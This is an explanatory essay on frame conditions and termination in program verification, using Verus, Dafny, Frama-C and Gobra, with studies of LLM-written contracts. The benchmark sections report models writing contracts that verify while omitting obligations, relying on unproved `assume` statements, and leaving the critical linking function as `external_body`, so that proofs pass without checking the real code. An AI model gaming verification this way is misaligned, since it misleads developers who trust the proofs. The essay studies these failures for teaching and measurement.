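fn search(v: &mut Vec<i32>, key: i32) -> (pos: Option<usize>)
    requires
        strictly_sorted(v@),
    ensures
        match pos {
            Some(i) => i < final(v)@.len() && final(v)@[i as int] == key,
            None => forall|i: int|
                0 <= i < final(v)@.len() ==> final(v)@[i] != key,
        },
{
    if v.len() == 0 {
        return None;
    }
    v.set(0, key);
    Some(0)
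}
```

The body uses the same trick as the Dafny version with `modifies a`, and it verifies because the postcondition constrains only the returned position in the final vector.

In Rust there is an even shorter cheat. A Dafny array has a fixed length, but a function with a mutable reference to a vector can also add and remove elements. The body

```rust
    v.clear();
    None
```

deletes everything and reports that the key is absent. This is true of the final vector, which is empty, so the body meets the contract for every input.

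As in Dafny, using `old` in the postcondition only partly fixes the contract. It rules out both bodies but still allows a correct binary search to empty the vector just before it returns.

Two features of Rust make this defect easier to notice than in Dafny. The caller must write `&mut` at the call, as in `search(&mut data, 5)`, which makes the permission to mutate visible there. A caller that has only a shared reference to the vector also cannot call this version of Search.

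### Structs with several fields

Functions that really do have to change something can have the same gap. Suppose a program stores the vector in a struct together with a count of searches and a limit on that count:

```rust
struct Catalogue {
    data: Vec<i32>,
    lookups: u64,
    limit: u64,
}

impl Catalogue {
    fn count_lookup(&mut self)
        requires
            self.lookups < u64::MAX,
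        ensures
            final(self).lookups == old(self).lookups + 1,
    {
        self.lookups = self.lookups + 1;
        self.data.clear();
        self.limit = 0;
    }
}
```

The contract correctly describes the counter, and Verus accepts the method even though it erases the data and sets the limit to zero. Even if the body only increased the counter, verified callers using this contract could no longer prove that the data was sorted after the call.

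### Restoring the frame

For Search, the best repair is to change the parameter to `v: &Vec<i32>`. The type checker then rejects `v.set` and `v.clear`, and the contract no longer needs `old` or `final` because the vector can't change during the call.

The next best choice is to pass a narrower mutable reference. The counting function could take `lookups: &mut u64` instead of the whole struct, and the caller would pass `&mut self.lookups`. Verus then keeps all established facts about the other two fields without an extra clause. Passing a reference like the one `vec_index_mut` returns does the same for a single vector element, which a Dafny `modifies` clause cannot name.

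If the method needs the whole struct, the author can add an equality for each untouched field:

```rust
            final(self).data@ == old(self).data@,
            final(self).limit == old(self).limit,
```

This list becomes incomplete as soon as somebody adds a fourth field. Verus also accepts Rust's struct-update syntax in specifications, so the author can describe the whole result at once:

```rust
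            *final(self) == (Catalogue {
                lookups: (old(self).lookups + 1) as u64,
                ..*old(self)
            }),
```

The last line inside the braces copies all remaining fields from the old struct, including any added later. But this may be too strict. For example, the standard library's `reserve` sets aside memory for future elements, and its contract guarantees only that the vector's view is unchanged. A method that called `reserve` on `data` might not be able to prove that the entire struct was otherwise the same.

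For larger data structures, the usual solution is an equality over the view. The Verus guide includes a map that stores its entries in a binary tree, with this postcondition for insertion:

```rust
            self@ == old(self)@.insert(key, value)
```

The example uses the older notation, in which `self@` is the final view. The view is a mathematical map, so this one line specifies the new entry and requires all the others to stay the same, but the method can still rearrange the tree. The standard library describes `push`, `insert` and `remove` on vectors in the same way.

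An equality over the view constrains only the state that the view includes. If the view of a `Catalogue` were just its sequence of numbers, a method could reset the counter and still satisfy the equality.

A shared reference protects the original object but does not constrain a new object that the function builds from it. The guide defines a type `WeirdInt` with two fields and a `clone` method that takes a shared reference. The method copies the first field and sets the second to zero, so the copy can differ from the original, but its contract mentions only the first field. Verified callers cannot rely on the copy being exact, because Verus does not prove that a map of cloned `WeirdInt` values equals the original map, but unverified code has no such protection.

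### Effects that reference types do not settle

Some Rust code changes data without a mutable reference to it, and some effects don't involve program data at all. Verus treats these cases differently:

| Effect | Treatment in the proof |
|---|---|
| Writing to a cell that has a data invariant | Tracked only as far as the invariant |
| Writing through a Verus pointer or permissioned cell | Forbidden without a permission, tracked exactly with one |
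| Changes made by a function with an assumed contract | Tracked as the contract and types describe them, without a check of the body |
| Printing, files and networks | Invisible unless a contract models them |

Rust has types such as `Cell` whose contents a program can change through a shared reference, a pattern called interior mutability. But Verus assumes that a value behind a shared reference never changes. Verus' *Interior Mutability* explains that Verus therefore represents a cell in the proof by an identifier, without its contents. As a result, a specification treats two different cells as unequal even if both contain 5.

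The simplest way to reason about the contents is `InvCell`, a cell with a condition that every stored value must satisfy. When code reads the cell, Verus assumes only that the value satisfies this condition. The guide's example is a function that caches the result of a slow computation. The cell is either empty or holds the correct result, so the function returns the correct result either way. Its contract doesn't reveal that it may write to the cell, but this is harmless here because the write doesn't change what the function returns.

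If the cell contained a vector and the condition required only that the vector be sorted, a function with a shared reference to the cell could replace [2, 5, 9] with [4], which is also sorted. A frame condition that compares the cell before and after the call could not forbid this, because the cell's value in the proof is the same identifier both times.

Programs that need to track the exact contents of shared, mutable data can use `PPtr`, a pointer type in the Verus standard library, or `PCell`, the corresponding cell type. Code can copy a `PPtr` freely, but using it requires a separate permission object called `PointsTo`, which exists only for verification and records the pointer's address and the contents of the memory there. According to Verus' *vstd 0.0.0-2025-11-05-1950* (2025), reading requires a shared reference to this permission, writing requires a mutable reference, and freeing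 the memory requires ownership.

Hance and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that writes 7 through one copy of a pointer and 9 through a second. Verus proves that a later read through a third copy gives 9. Several writable pointers to the same memory would ordinarily defeat Rust's rules for references, but here those rules apply to the permission, and there is only one. A function that cannot obtain the permission cannot write to the memory, however many copies of the pointer it has.

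The contracts for these operations need their own frame conditions. The contract for `write` guarantees that the memory holds the new value and that the permission still belongs to the same pointer. Without the second guarantee, Verus could not prove the precondition of the caller's next read.

A program can also put a permission inside an invariant, a container that code can open through a shared reference. Verus needs subtle checks to make this safe, and Hance and colleagues found that one had been wrong for several years. Verus enforced certain restrictions when the program closed the container, but a program that runs forever may never close it.

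**Functions with assumed contracts.** Verus accepts the frame conditions of `external_body` and `assume_specification` functions without proof, like the rest of their contracts, but the parameter types still help. The external `Shuffle` that misled Dafny would have this declaration in Rust:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn shuffle(v: &mut Vec<i32>) { /* unverified code */ }
```

With no postcondition, Verus assumes nothing about the vector's contents after the call. If the program then calls Search, Verus reports that it cannot prove the vector is sorted. Omitting a frame condition is therefore safe here, whereas omitting `modifies a` in Dafny was not. However, somebody might remove the error by adding `ensures final(v)@ == old(v)@`, a false postcondition that Verus accepts.

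The types can also be misleading. An external function could take `&Vec<i32>` and change the vector in an `unsafe` block, where Rust relies on the programmer to follow some of its rules. Verus would still assume that the vector had not changed. For external traits, which are interfaces that many types can implement, the Verus guide warns that Verus assumes the contract holds for every implementation, including future ones.

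Trusting some unverified code is hard to avoid. Verus assumes that Rust's own `Vec` meets its contracts, including the guarantee that `reserve` preserves the elements, but it has not verified the `Vec` code. The soundness proof by Hance and colleagues does not cover these assumptions.

**Input and output.** In the final version of the guide's `octuple` example, a function marked `external_body` prints the result. It has a precondition on the size of the number but no postcondition, so calling it has no effect in the proof. A verified Search could call such a function with no change to Search's contract.

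As in Dafny, the remedy is to represent such effects as data. HAMR, a tool that generates code for embedded systems, does this for messages between components. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification* explains that the tool adds verification-only variables for the values at each component's ports, and adds contracts for the functions that send and receive those values. A postcondition can then refer to what a component sent.

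### Frame lemmas for a doubly linked list

Each node in a doubly linked list links to the next and previous nodes. A node's two neighbours therefore both refer to it, which ordinary mutable references do not allow. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) studies how well language models can verify such lists in Verus. Its main example stores all the nodes in one vector and uses their positions as links. Rust accepts this, but a method with `&mut self` may then write to any node, and the types no longer separate one node from another.

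When a program appends D to the list A, B, C, it changes C's forward link and fills in D. The route from A to C uses neither of the changed links, but Verus has to prove that C is still reachable from A. Reachability is defined recursively, and the solver unfolds recursive definitions only to a limited depth, so the programmer needs a frame lemma, a separate proof that writing to one part of the list preserves a property of the rest.

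A doubly linked list needs at least two of these frame lemmas, one for the forward links and one for the backward links. In an early experiment focused on reachability, the researchers assumed exactly these two without proof. Antoneac and colleagues do not count the frame lemmas separately, but they report that every structural property needs a proof in each direction and list four kinds: preservation under unrelated writes, monotonicity, extension by one step and transitivity. A complete proof therefore needs at least eight lemmas. Every helper function that takes the list as a mutable reference also needs an equality for each field it does not change.

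Operations with several steps cause further difficulty because `old(self)` always refers to the state at the start of the function. For example, appending a node allocates a slot, links it, and then updates the end of the list. To use a fact about the state after allocation, the programmer has to save a verification-only copy of that state before the next write.

In one experiment, the researchers used Claude to verify all eight list operations against a twelve-part invariant. The first version contained 75 `assume` statements, which make Verus accept facts without proof. Adding explicit conditions against cycles and five lemmas removed 17. Claude removed another 44 by saving the linking function's guarantees before later writes made them unavailable, and by strengthening the allocation contract. Three more were proved directly. Verus then reported 45 verified items and no errors, although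 11 `assume` statements remained.

The researchers turned this experience into a skill, a set of instructions and examples that a coding agent loads before it starts. They tried it with several models on three list implementations:

| List implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Unproved axioms | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in a vector | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 |
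| Positions in a vector | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
| Positions in a vector, first run | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Positions in a vector, second run | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Rust's standard linked list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 |

These are single runs with slightly different prompts, so they are weak evidence about which model is better. They do show that assumptions can leave important code unchecked. In the Claude 4.6 run on the vector-based list, the function that sets the links between nodes was marked `external_body`, so Verus never checked the writes that matter most. The last two rows contain no `assume` statements, but most or all of the operations that change the list have assumed contracts, so the proof cannot reveal bugs in those operations.

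Both Claude 4.8 runs proved everything, but the second run's contracts are stronger. The first run's contracts fix which nodes are in the list and which are at the ends, but not the order of the nodes in between. An append operation that also swapped two middle nodes could satisfy such a contract. The second run added a verification-only sequence that records the order, and its contracts rule out the swap by specifying exactly how each operation changes that sequence. Its file is also about a third shorter.

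## Missing frame conditions in model-written contracts

Language models often write contracts that verify but leave out part of what the task requires, such as a frame condition. The Dafny and Verus studies count missing frame conditions together with other omissions, so they don't show how often frame conditions are missing. Studies of C come closer to measuring this. In one, a tool that uses a language model to write contracts produced error-free frame clauses for only a third of 84 functions from real systems.

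### A benchmark that freezes the model's contract

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called VeriCodeBench in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*. It has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The verifiers are Frama-C, OpenJML, Verus and Nagini, which checks Python programs. Each problem has four steps:

1. The model reads a requirement in ordinary language and a fixed function signature, and writes a contract.
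2. The model writes code to meet that contract, which it can no longer change.
3. The verifier checks the code against the contract.
4. A scoring program compares the contract with a hidden list of obligations that people compiled for the problem. The list can include preconditions, postconditions, frame conditions and rules about exceptions.

A problem counts as a full success only if the code verifies and the contract covers every hidden obligation. Freezing the contract stops the model from deleting a clause it cannot prove.

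The scoring program looks for a set of the model's clauses that covers each obligation g. Writing Φ for those clauses joined with "and", the test is

**g ⇒ Φ, if g is a precondition**

**Φ ⇒ g, if g is any other obligation**

Suppose the task is to store a number `x` at position `i` of a vector:

| Hidden obligation | Model's clause | Test | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition: `i` is a legal index | `i` is a legal index other than the last | Obligation ⇒ clause | No |
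| Postcondition: position `i` holds `x` | Position `i` holds `x` and the length is unchanged | Clause ⇒ obligation | Yes |
| Frame condition: all other elements are unchanged | None | Clause ⇒ obligation | No |

The model's precondition is too strict, because the function should also work for the last position. If the scorer tested whether the model's precondition implies the reference's, as it does for guarantees, this clause would earn credit, and so would `requires false`, which implies everything. If it tested whether the reference's guarantees imply the model's, as it does for preconditions, `ensures true` would earn credit for every guarantee. Yan and colleagues used the same directions as the scorer when they compared Dafny contracts with references.

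As Qian and colleagues state it, the precondition test requires only that some of the model's clauses follow from the obligation, so it does not penalize an additional clause that is too strict. A contract that requires `i` to be both a legal index and greater than the vector's length would get credit for the first clause, even though the contradiction would let any code verify. Full success therefore does not rule out a vacuous proof, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage alone does not rule out contracts that are too restrictive.

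### How much the contracts left out

Qian and colleagues tested four models. When each model wrote one contract and one program per problem, an average of 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% also had a contract that covered every obligation. (The published counts for each language give a slightly lower average, 43.9%.)

| Language | Claude Sonnet 5: verified | Claude Sonnet 5: verified and fully covered | Four-model average: verified | Four-model average: verified and fully covered |
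|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 | 56.3 | 16.8 |
| Java | 90 | 65 | 81.5 | 47.0 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 | 71.8 | 49.0 |
| Python | 79 | 76 | 74.5 | 63.0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the strongest model, but 28 of its 96 verified Rust programs and 43 of its 73 verified C programs had contracts that did not cover every obligation.

Qian and colleagues do not publish coverage by type of obligation, so their totals cannot show whether missing frame conditions explain the gap in C, where pointers make these conditions hardest to state. The totals also include other kinds of omission. In one Python problem, for example, a function returns `x` or `y` depending on a flag, and the model's contract described only the case where the flag is true. Many problems have no state to preserve, such as a Rust function that tests whether a number is even.

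The prompts may also explain part of the gap. The C prompt called for a "minimal but useful" contract, which could encourage a model to leave things out, while the Java prompt called for narrow frames. The problems also differ between languages, so Qian and colleagues advise against treating the four sets of results as a controlled comparison.

Another part of the gap may come from the scorer. One Rust problem shortens a vector by one element, with separate obligations for the length, the changed element and the remaining elements. Claude Sonnet 5 first described the result with a single equation about part of the vector and got credit for two of the three. A later contract got full credit by stating separately that the length falls by one and that each remaining element keeps its value, which is a frame condition. However, if the original equation set the final vector equal to the old one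 without its last element, it already implied both statements, and the scorer failed to derive one of them. Some contracts scored as incomplete in the 44.1% figure may therefore be complete.

A separate comparison suggests that difficulty of proof is not the only reason models omit obligations. Kimi K2.7 Code verified 91 Rust programs against its own contracts, but only 57 of those programs had contracts with full coverage. When Qian and colleagues gave it complete reference contracts, it again verified 91, although four programs newly verified and four others, including two that modify vectors, no longer did.

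### Listing the constraints first

Qian and colleagues tested a remedy called CodeNova. In the first of its two parts, the model lists the task's individual constraints before it writes the contract. In the Rust prompt, this list explicitly includes the "mutation frame" along with preconditions, postconditions and other conditions. The model then translates the list into a contract, which must describe every mutation and every unchanged region. Finally, it checks the contract against the requirement and revises it if anything is missing.

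The second part begins after the model has written the code. If verification fails, the model uses the error messages to repair the code and its loop annotations, but it still cannot change the contract.

| Method | Average coverage of obligations | Verified | Verified and fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 71.6% | 71.0% | 44.1% |
| Constraint list | 77.6% | 65.6% | 45.6% |
| Direct generation with repair | 71.6% | 80.3% | 46.8% |
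| Constraint list with repair | 77.6% | 75.7% | 49.1% |

The constraint list improved coverage for every model in every language, but fewer programs verified. The worst case was Kimi K2.7 Code in Rust, where verified programs fell from 91 to 60 and full successes from 57 to 43. For Claude Sonnet 5 in C, verified programs fell from 73 to 56 and full successes from 30 to 23.

Some of this loss is what one would expect from better contracts, because code that met an incomplete contract may not meet a complete one. But some contracts had full coverage beforehand and still became harder to satisfy. In one C problem, a function adds the number behind pointer `b` to the number behind pointer `a`. The direct contract covered both hidden obligations and verified. With the constraint list, the contract also included a frame condition for `b`:

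```c
/*@ ensures *a == \old(*a) + \old(*b);
    ensures *b == \old(*b); */
```

Frama-C proved four of the five resulting goals but timed out on the new one. The contract lets a caller pass the same address twice. If both pointers refer to a location containing 3, the first line requires a final value of 6 and the second requires 3. No code that returns can satisfy both. The frame condition was sensible, but it needed a precondition that `a` and `b` refer to separate memory.

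Repair helped when the contract could be met. In a Rust problem, the constraint list led the model to add a frame condition that a vector is unchanged. The program then failed because its signature used a shared reference where the code needed a mutable one. Making the reference mutable fixed the error without weakening the contract.

Repair cannot make up for an obligation that the contract omits. With direct generation, repair raised DeepSeek V3.2's count of verified C programs from 34 to 60, but its full successes rose only from 8 to 11.

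The experiment doesn't show how much the request for a mutation frame contributed. Average coverage in Rust rose from 68.0% to 72.0%. It rose more in C, from 51.2% to 63.6%, although the C prompt for listing constraints has no separate entry for frames. A later C prompt requests an `assigns` clause, ACSL's equivalent of `modifies`, but together with preconditions and postconditions.

### Generated assigns clauses in C

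In *AutoFraming*, Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) measured frame conditions separately. They tested Preguss and AutoSpec, two tools that use language models to write ACSL contracts for existing C code. One set of test functions came from real systems, including an operating system for small devices and a parser for security certificates, and the other from a collection of small Frama-C exercises.

| Functions | Tool | Proof goals proved | Functions with no frame error |
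|---|---|---|---|
| 84 from real systems | Preguss | 94.0% | 28 (33.3%) |
| 51 exercises | Preguss | 96.0% | 41 (80.4%) |
| 51 exercises | AutoSpec | 86.4% | 23 (45.1%) |

Preguss proved nearly all its goals on the real systems even though 56 functions, two thirds of the total, had a frame error. The `assigns` clause was missing or incomplete in 51 of them and failed its checks in the other five. The share of proved goals is therefore a poor measure of frame correctness, because a missing clause may create no goal at all, whereas a false one creates a goal that the verifier cannot prove.

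The 33.3% figure understates the share of contracts that tell callers what stays the same, because Zhou and colleagues also required each clause to list the inputs that affect the written value. They treat `assigns *dest` as an error if it should be `assigns *dest \from *src`. The shorter clause still guarantees that nothing except `*dest` changes, which is what a Dafny `modifies` clause guarantees. The share of contracts without that guarantee must be lower than two thirds, but Zhou and colleagues do not report it.

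However, Zhou and colleagues excluded the hardest cases from the 84 functions. These were functions whose contracts need inductive predicates, which are recursive definitions often used to describe linked data structures. Preguss produced error-free frames for only 3.3% of the excluded functions.

A correct list of writes can also be insufficient. One function in the study reads two numbers from an array `buf` and stores their sum at the address `eaten`. It copies `buf[0]` to that address and then adds `buf[1]`. Preguss wrote a contract with the clause `assigns *eaten`, and Frama-C proved the contract completely. Suppose `buf` contains [3, 5] and a caller passes the address of `buf[1]` as `eaten`. The first write replaces 5 with 3, so the function stores 6 instead of 8. As in the problem with pointers `a` and `b`, the contract needs a precondition that requires the two memory regions to be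 separate.

Zhou and colleagues' own tool, AutoFraming, works out the frame by analysing the code:

1. It finds the writes that a caller could observe, the inputs that affect them, and the pointers that must not overlap.
2. It turns this information into frame clauses and separation preconditions.
3. A language model writes the rest of the contract around them, and revises it if verification fails.
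4. The tool rejects any revision that deletes or weakens the frame.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this produced error-free frames for 78 of the 84 functions. When the researchers left out the second step, which writes the clauses, the total fell to 54. Using the tool to improve Preguss's contracts raised the number of functions without frame errors from 28 to 80, while just asking a model to refine the contracts raised it to 52.

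This approach suits code that people already trust, because it takes the frame from what the code does rather than from what it should do. For a C version of the Search that overwrites the first element of its array, the analysis would find that write and add a clause permitting it. When a model writes both the code and the contract, the frame has to come from the requirement, as in VeriCodeBench.

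Other studies of generated C contracts measure only proof success. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes an earlier tool from the same team, which reached a full-proof rate of 96% on 604 programs with Gemini 3. The tool's prompts can produce frame clauses, but the headline result does not report them separately. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) had three models annotate 355 programs. They say they asked for preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and do not mention `assigns` clauses. For every model, the median program had all its goals proved, but they warn that some annotations were trivially true.

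### Dafny programs with several functions

A missing frame condition mainly causes problems for callers, so programs with several functions should be a better test than isolated routines. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) presents DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 Dafny programs with two to five functions each. The researchers removed the `requires`, `ensures`, `reads`, `modifies` and `decreases` clauses, and models had to write contracts that would make the whole program verify. On the 300 programs in which each function passes its result to the next, the best model succeeded on only 2% with eight attempts per program.

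In a 2025 version of the paper, which covered only those 300 programs, Xu and colleagues classified 900 failures. They attributed 353 (39.2%) to "specification fragility", which includes missing conditions, conditions of the wrong strength, and inconsistent `reads` and `modifies` clauses. They did not count frame errors separately. Their main example is a weak postcondition, not a frame error. In it, a function sums a number's digits but does not guarantee the non-negative result that the next function requires.

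The low scores are also hard to interpret. The prompt in the 2025 version told models to fill in loop invariants and assertions and to leave the given preconditions and postconditions unchanged. But the benchmark had removed those clauses, so the models may have failed partly because the instructions did not match the task.

Frame errors were probably rare in these programs. Xu and colleagues built them from LeetCode problems and kept only functions with one input and one output. The published examples mostly take integers or sequences, which are immutable in Dafny. One allocates an array, but only for its own use, which needs no `modifies` clause.

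### Weak contracts that verify

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) looked for weaknesses in contracts that had already verified. It tried to classify the contracts of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks of model-written Dafny code as strong or weak. A strong contract allows exactly one outcome for each valid input, and a weak one allows more than one for some valid input. The outcome includes the final contents of everything in the `modifies` clause, so a missing frame condition can make a contract weak.

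To show that a contract is weak, the researchers need a second implementation that meets the same contract but behaves differently on some input. They search for one using an extended version of *MutDafny* (2025), a tool that makes small changes to a program and checks whether it still verifies. One change they added sets the first or last element of a collection to a default value, which could reveal that a contract fails to protect that element.

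One way to show that a contract is strong is to write a method that calls the original twice, with equal inputs in separate memory. Dafny has to prove that both calls produce the same results and final state. Because Dafny ignores the original's body when it checks a call, it can prove this only if the contract determines the outcome.

Silva and colleagues found that 3,323 of the contracts (85.0%) were weak. They do not report how many were weak because of a missing frame condition, and their definition also includes contracts that nobody would consider defective. Even the original Search contract is weak by that definition, because it allows any negative number when the key is absent.

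Their method is still better suited to frames than an earlier checker from VeriEquivBench, one of the two benchmarks. That checker does not compare changes to the fields of the method's own object, so it could rate a contract as strong even if the contract let a method that counts searches reset every other field. It also does not compare the contents of an array that a method both modifies and returns, though Silva and colleagues say this second gap caused no wrong classifications in their data.

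### Benchmarks without state to protect

Silva and colleagues note that their benchmark methods are self-contained and that industrial Dafny code has more heap memory to track. Much of the other evidence about model-written contracts has the same bias. A function that takes numbers or immutable sequences and returns a new value cannot overwrite any of the caller's data, so a model can get a perfect score on such functions without writing a frame condition.

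The Verus contracts that Agarwal and colleagues tested are predicates about a problem's input and output. They do not describe program state before and after a call, so even a high score does not show whether a model would write the conditions needed to keep a caller's data unchanged. The missing postconditions that Vempaty and colleagues found do not show whether models omit frame conditions either, since most of the HumanEval problems require only a return value.

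Dafny tasks that only read an array are slightly more informative. The default frame protects the array, so the defect appears only if a model adds an unnecessary `modifies` clause. A benchmark could count those clauses, but that would not test whether a model can describe a necessary change and protect everything else.

A frame condition matters only when a routine modifies part of some existing data, such as by replacing one element of a vector or removing the last. VeriCodeBench has groups of problems that involve such changes in all four languages, and in Rust they form a separate category. Publishing the scores for that category, with frame conditions counted separately, would give the first direct estimate for Verus among the benchmarks described here.

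## Why a program that never returns meets every postcondition

A postcondition describes the state in which a routine returns. If the routine never returns, there is no such state, so nothing can violate the postcondition. A realistic precondition and a complete frame don't prevent this, because neither ensures that the call ends.

### Partial and total correctness

A program is partially correct if its postcondition holds whenever it starts in a state that satisfies its precondition and then returns. It is totally correct if it also always returns. Robert Floyd's 1967 work on flowcharts proved termination separately from claims about results. Hoare's 1969 triples covered only partial correctness, and Hoare said his rules gave no basis for proving termination. Dijkstra's weakest precondition, from 1975, covers total correctness.

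Let C(s, s′) mean that the code C can start in state s and end in state s′. Partial correctness requires, for all s and s′,

**P(s) ∧ C(s, s′) ⇒ Q(s′)**

A contradictory precondition makes P(s) false for every s, and an endless loop makes C(s, s′) false for every s and s′, so in both cases the implication is true for any Q.

Take the loop `while true { }` and call it L. If wlp stands for the version of the weakest precondition that leaves termination out, then for every Q

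```text
wlp(L, Q)  =  true
wp(L, Q)   =  false
```

The first line means that L is partially correct for any contract, even one with the postcondition `false`. The second means that no starting state guarantees that L ends in a state satisfying Q, even if Q is `true`. L is therefore totally correct only under a contradictory precondition.

Gobra, a verifier for the language Go, checks only partial correctness by default. The Viper Project's *Termination* gives an example of a function that has the postcondition `false` and contains an endless loop followed by `return 0`. Gobra accepts both this function and a caller that asserts that the result is 1. The assertion can't fail because execution never reaches it.

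*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) defines the meaning of a subset of Dafny through an interpreter that must stop even when the program it runs loops forever. The interpreter starts with a finite number of clock ticks. Each call and each pass through a loop uses one tick, and if none are left, the interpreter stops and reports a timeout. A program is partially correct if it gives a right result with every number of ticks that avoids a timeout. It is totally correct if, for each valid input, some number of ticks avoids a timeout and the result is right. L times out with any number of ticks, so it is partially correct for every postcondition.

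### Proving that a loop ends

An invariant alone is enough to prove partial correctness. For L, the invariant `true` works because it holds on entry and the empty body preserves it. The invariant must also imply Q when the guard is false. This condition is true ∧ ¬true ⇒ Q, which is valid because its left side is false.

Total correctness also needs a termination measure V, a value that falls at every iteration and cannot fall forever. For a loop with guard E, body S and invariant J, an integer measure adds two conditions:

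```text
J ∧ E          ⇒  V ≥ 0
J ∧ E ∧ V = v  ⇒  wp(S, V < v)
```

Here v records the measure at the start of an iteration. If V starts at 10, the loop can run at most 11 times before V drops below zero. L has no such measure, because its body changes nothing.

V may be negative once the loop has stopped. In an example from Dafny's *Termination*, a loop increases `i` from 0 in steps of 5 while `i < 11`. The measure `11 - i` ends at −4, which is acceptable because the guard is then false.

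### A Search that never returns

Suppose somebody changes `lo := mid + 1` to `lo := mid` in the original Search. On the array [1, 3] with key 2, the loop then runs as follows:

| Iteration | `lo`, `hi` before | `mid` | Comparison | `lo`, `hi` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 3 is greater than 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 is less than 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 is less than 2 | 0, 1 |

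Every later iteration repeats the third. The invariants still hold because the bounds are in order and the only position outside the remaining range contains 3, which is not the key.

The loop invariants hold on every other input too. With the correct assignment, Dafny has to prove that the key is absent from every position up to and including `mid`, while the wrong one requires this only for the positions before `mid`, which is easier to prove. The bounds condition becomes `0 <= mid <= hi`, which also follows from what Dafny had to prove before. Neither exit has changed, so `return mid` still returns a position that holds the key and the loop guard is still false at `return -1`, which makes the altered Search partially correct.

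The termination check rejects a binary search that raises `lo` only to `mid`. The measure is `hi - lo`, the number of elements left to search. Lowering `hi` to `mid` reduces it because `mid` is less than `hi`, and raising `lo` to `mid + 1` reduces it because `mid` is at least `lo`. But when one element is left, `mid` equals `lo`, so raising `lo` to `mid` leaves the measure at 1.

Tests can easily miss this bug. The altered Search finds every key in the array and correctly returns −1 for a key smaller than every element. It hangs for any absent key larger than the first element, because the last element below that key never leaves the range. On [2, 5, 9], searches for 2, 5, 9 and 1 all work, but a search for 4 never ends.

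The Viper Project's page shows the same mistake in a Go binary search, which Gobra verifies unless the programmer requests a termination check. This version doesn't exit when it finds the key, so it can hang even if the key is present, as when searching [0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8] for 8. The page also warns against using the upper bound alone as the measure, since it stays the same whenever the lower bound rises.

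### Dafny's termination rules

Dafny requires a termination proof by default. Gobra checks termination only on request, and Verus's check is weaker than Dafny's. Dafny programmers often don't notice the requirement, because Dafny guesses a termination measure when they leave one out. For a loop guard of the form `A < B`, it guesses `B - A`. The guard in `Search` is `lo < hi`, so Dafny guesses `hi - lo` and verifies the correct version without a `decreases` clause.

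For a recursive routine, Dafny usually guesses that the termination measure is the list of parameters in order. It compares such lists from left to right, and the first component that differs decides which list is smaller. Suppose Search were recursive, with parameters `a`, `key`, `lo` and `hi`. A call that raises `lo` would make the list larger, so the guess would fail and the programmer would have to write `decreases hi - lo`. According to *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017), the error message in such cases suggests supplying a `decreases` clause.

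The programmer doesn't have to supply a termination measure for non-recursive calls. According to the Dafny manual, Dafny puts two hidden components at the front of every `decreases` list, the module's place in the dependency order and the routine's place in the call graph. Neither rises at a call, and at least one falls unless the call is part of a recursive cycle.

A termination proof may also depend on the postcondition. Nezamabadi and colleagues use McCarthy's 91 function as an example. For n above 100, it returns n − 10. Otherwise, it calls itself on n + 11 and then on the result, and always returns 91. A suitable termination measure is 100 − n. The first recursive call reduces it, but the second does so only if the result of the first is greater than n. The postcondition guarantees this because it implies that the first call returns n + 1 if n is at least 90, and 91 if n is smaller.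 If the postcondition left out the value of the result, the termination proof would fail.

To switch the proof off, a programmer writes `decreases *`. With that mark, Dafny accepts a Search that does nothing at all:

```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  requires StrictlySorted(a)
  ensures pos >= 0 ==> pos < a.Length && a[pos] == key
  ensures pos < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
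  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The precondition is realistic, the frame is empty, and both `ensures` clauses are the original ones. The check for contradictory assumptions should give a warning here, because the code after `while true` is unreachable. It would not help with the `lo := mid` version, because the exits in that version are reachable on many inputs.

A method must be marked `decreases *` if it contains a loop with that mark or calls a method with it, so if `Main` calls this Search, `Main` needs the mark too. Unlike a contradictory `requires` clause, `decreases *` can therefore spread up to `Main`. Someone who reads only `Main` can then see that the program might not terminate, but not which call or loop is responsible. A Java service that calls the compiled Search carries no such warning.

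This defect keeps an ordinary caller from ever reaching its next step, but it doesn't give the caller a wrong answer to act on, whereas the other two defects can.

Dafny can also miss an endless loop in a trusted declaration, because the declaration has no body to check. Dafny assumes that the routine returns unless the author adds `decreases *`. Gobra lets programmers make this assumption even for a routine with a body, by writing `decreases _`. The Viper Project gives the example of a mistyped Fibonacci function that calls itself with the same argument. With `decreases _`, Gobra accepts both the function and a proof that its caller terminates, although the code after the call would never run.

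### Why functions and lemmas must terminate

Dafny allows `decreases *` only on compiled loops and methods. Functions, lemmas and other ghost code, which is used only for verification, must always terminate.

For functions, the reason is that their definitions serve as facts in proofs. Consider this one:

```dafny
function Bad(x: int): int {
  Bad(x) + 1
}
```

If Dafny accepted a function `Bad` defined by Bad(x) = Bad(x) + 1, it could subtract Bad(x) from both sides and derive 0 = 1, even if no program ever ran `Bad`.

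*Well-founded Functions and Extreme Predicates in Dafny* (Leino, 2015) treats a recursive definition as an equation f = F(f), where F is not itself recursive. Such an equation may have no solution, as with `Bad`, or more than one. It has exactly one if every recursive call goes down in a well-founded order (one without infinite descending chains). The termination check therefore establishes that the function exists.

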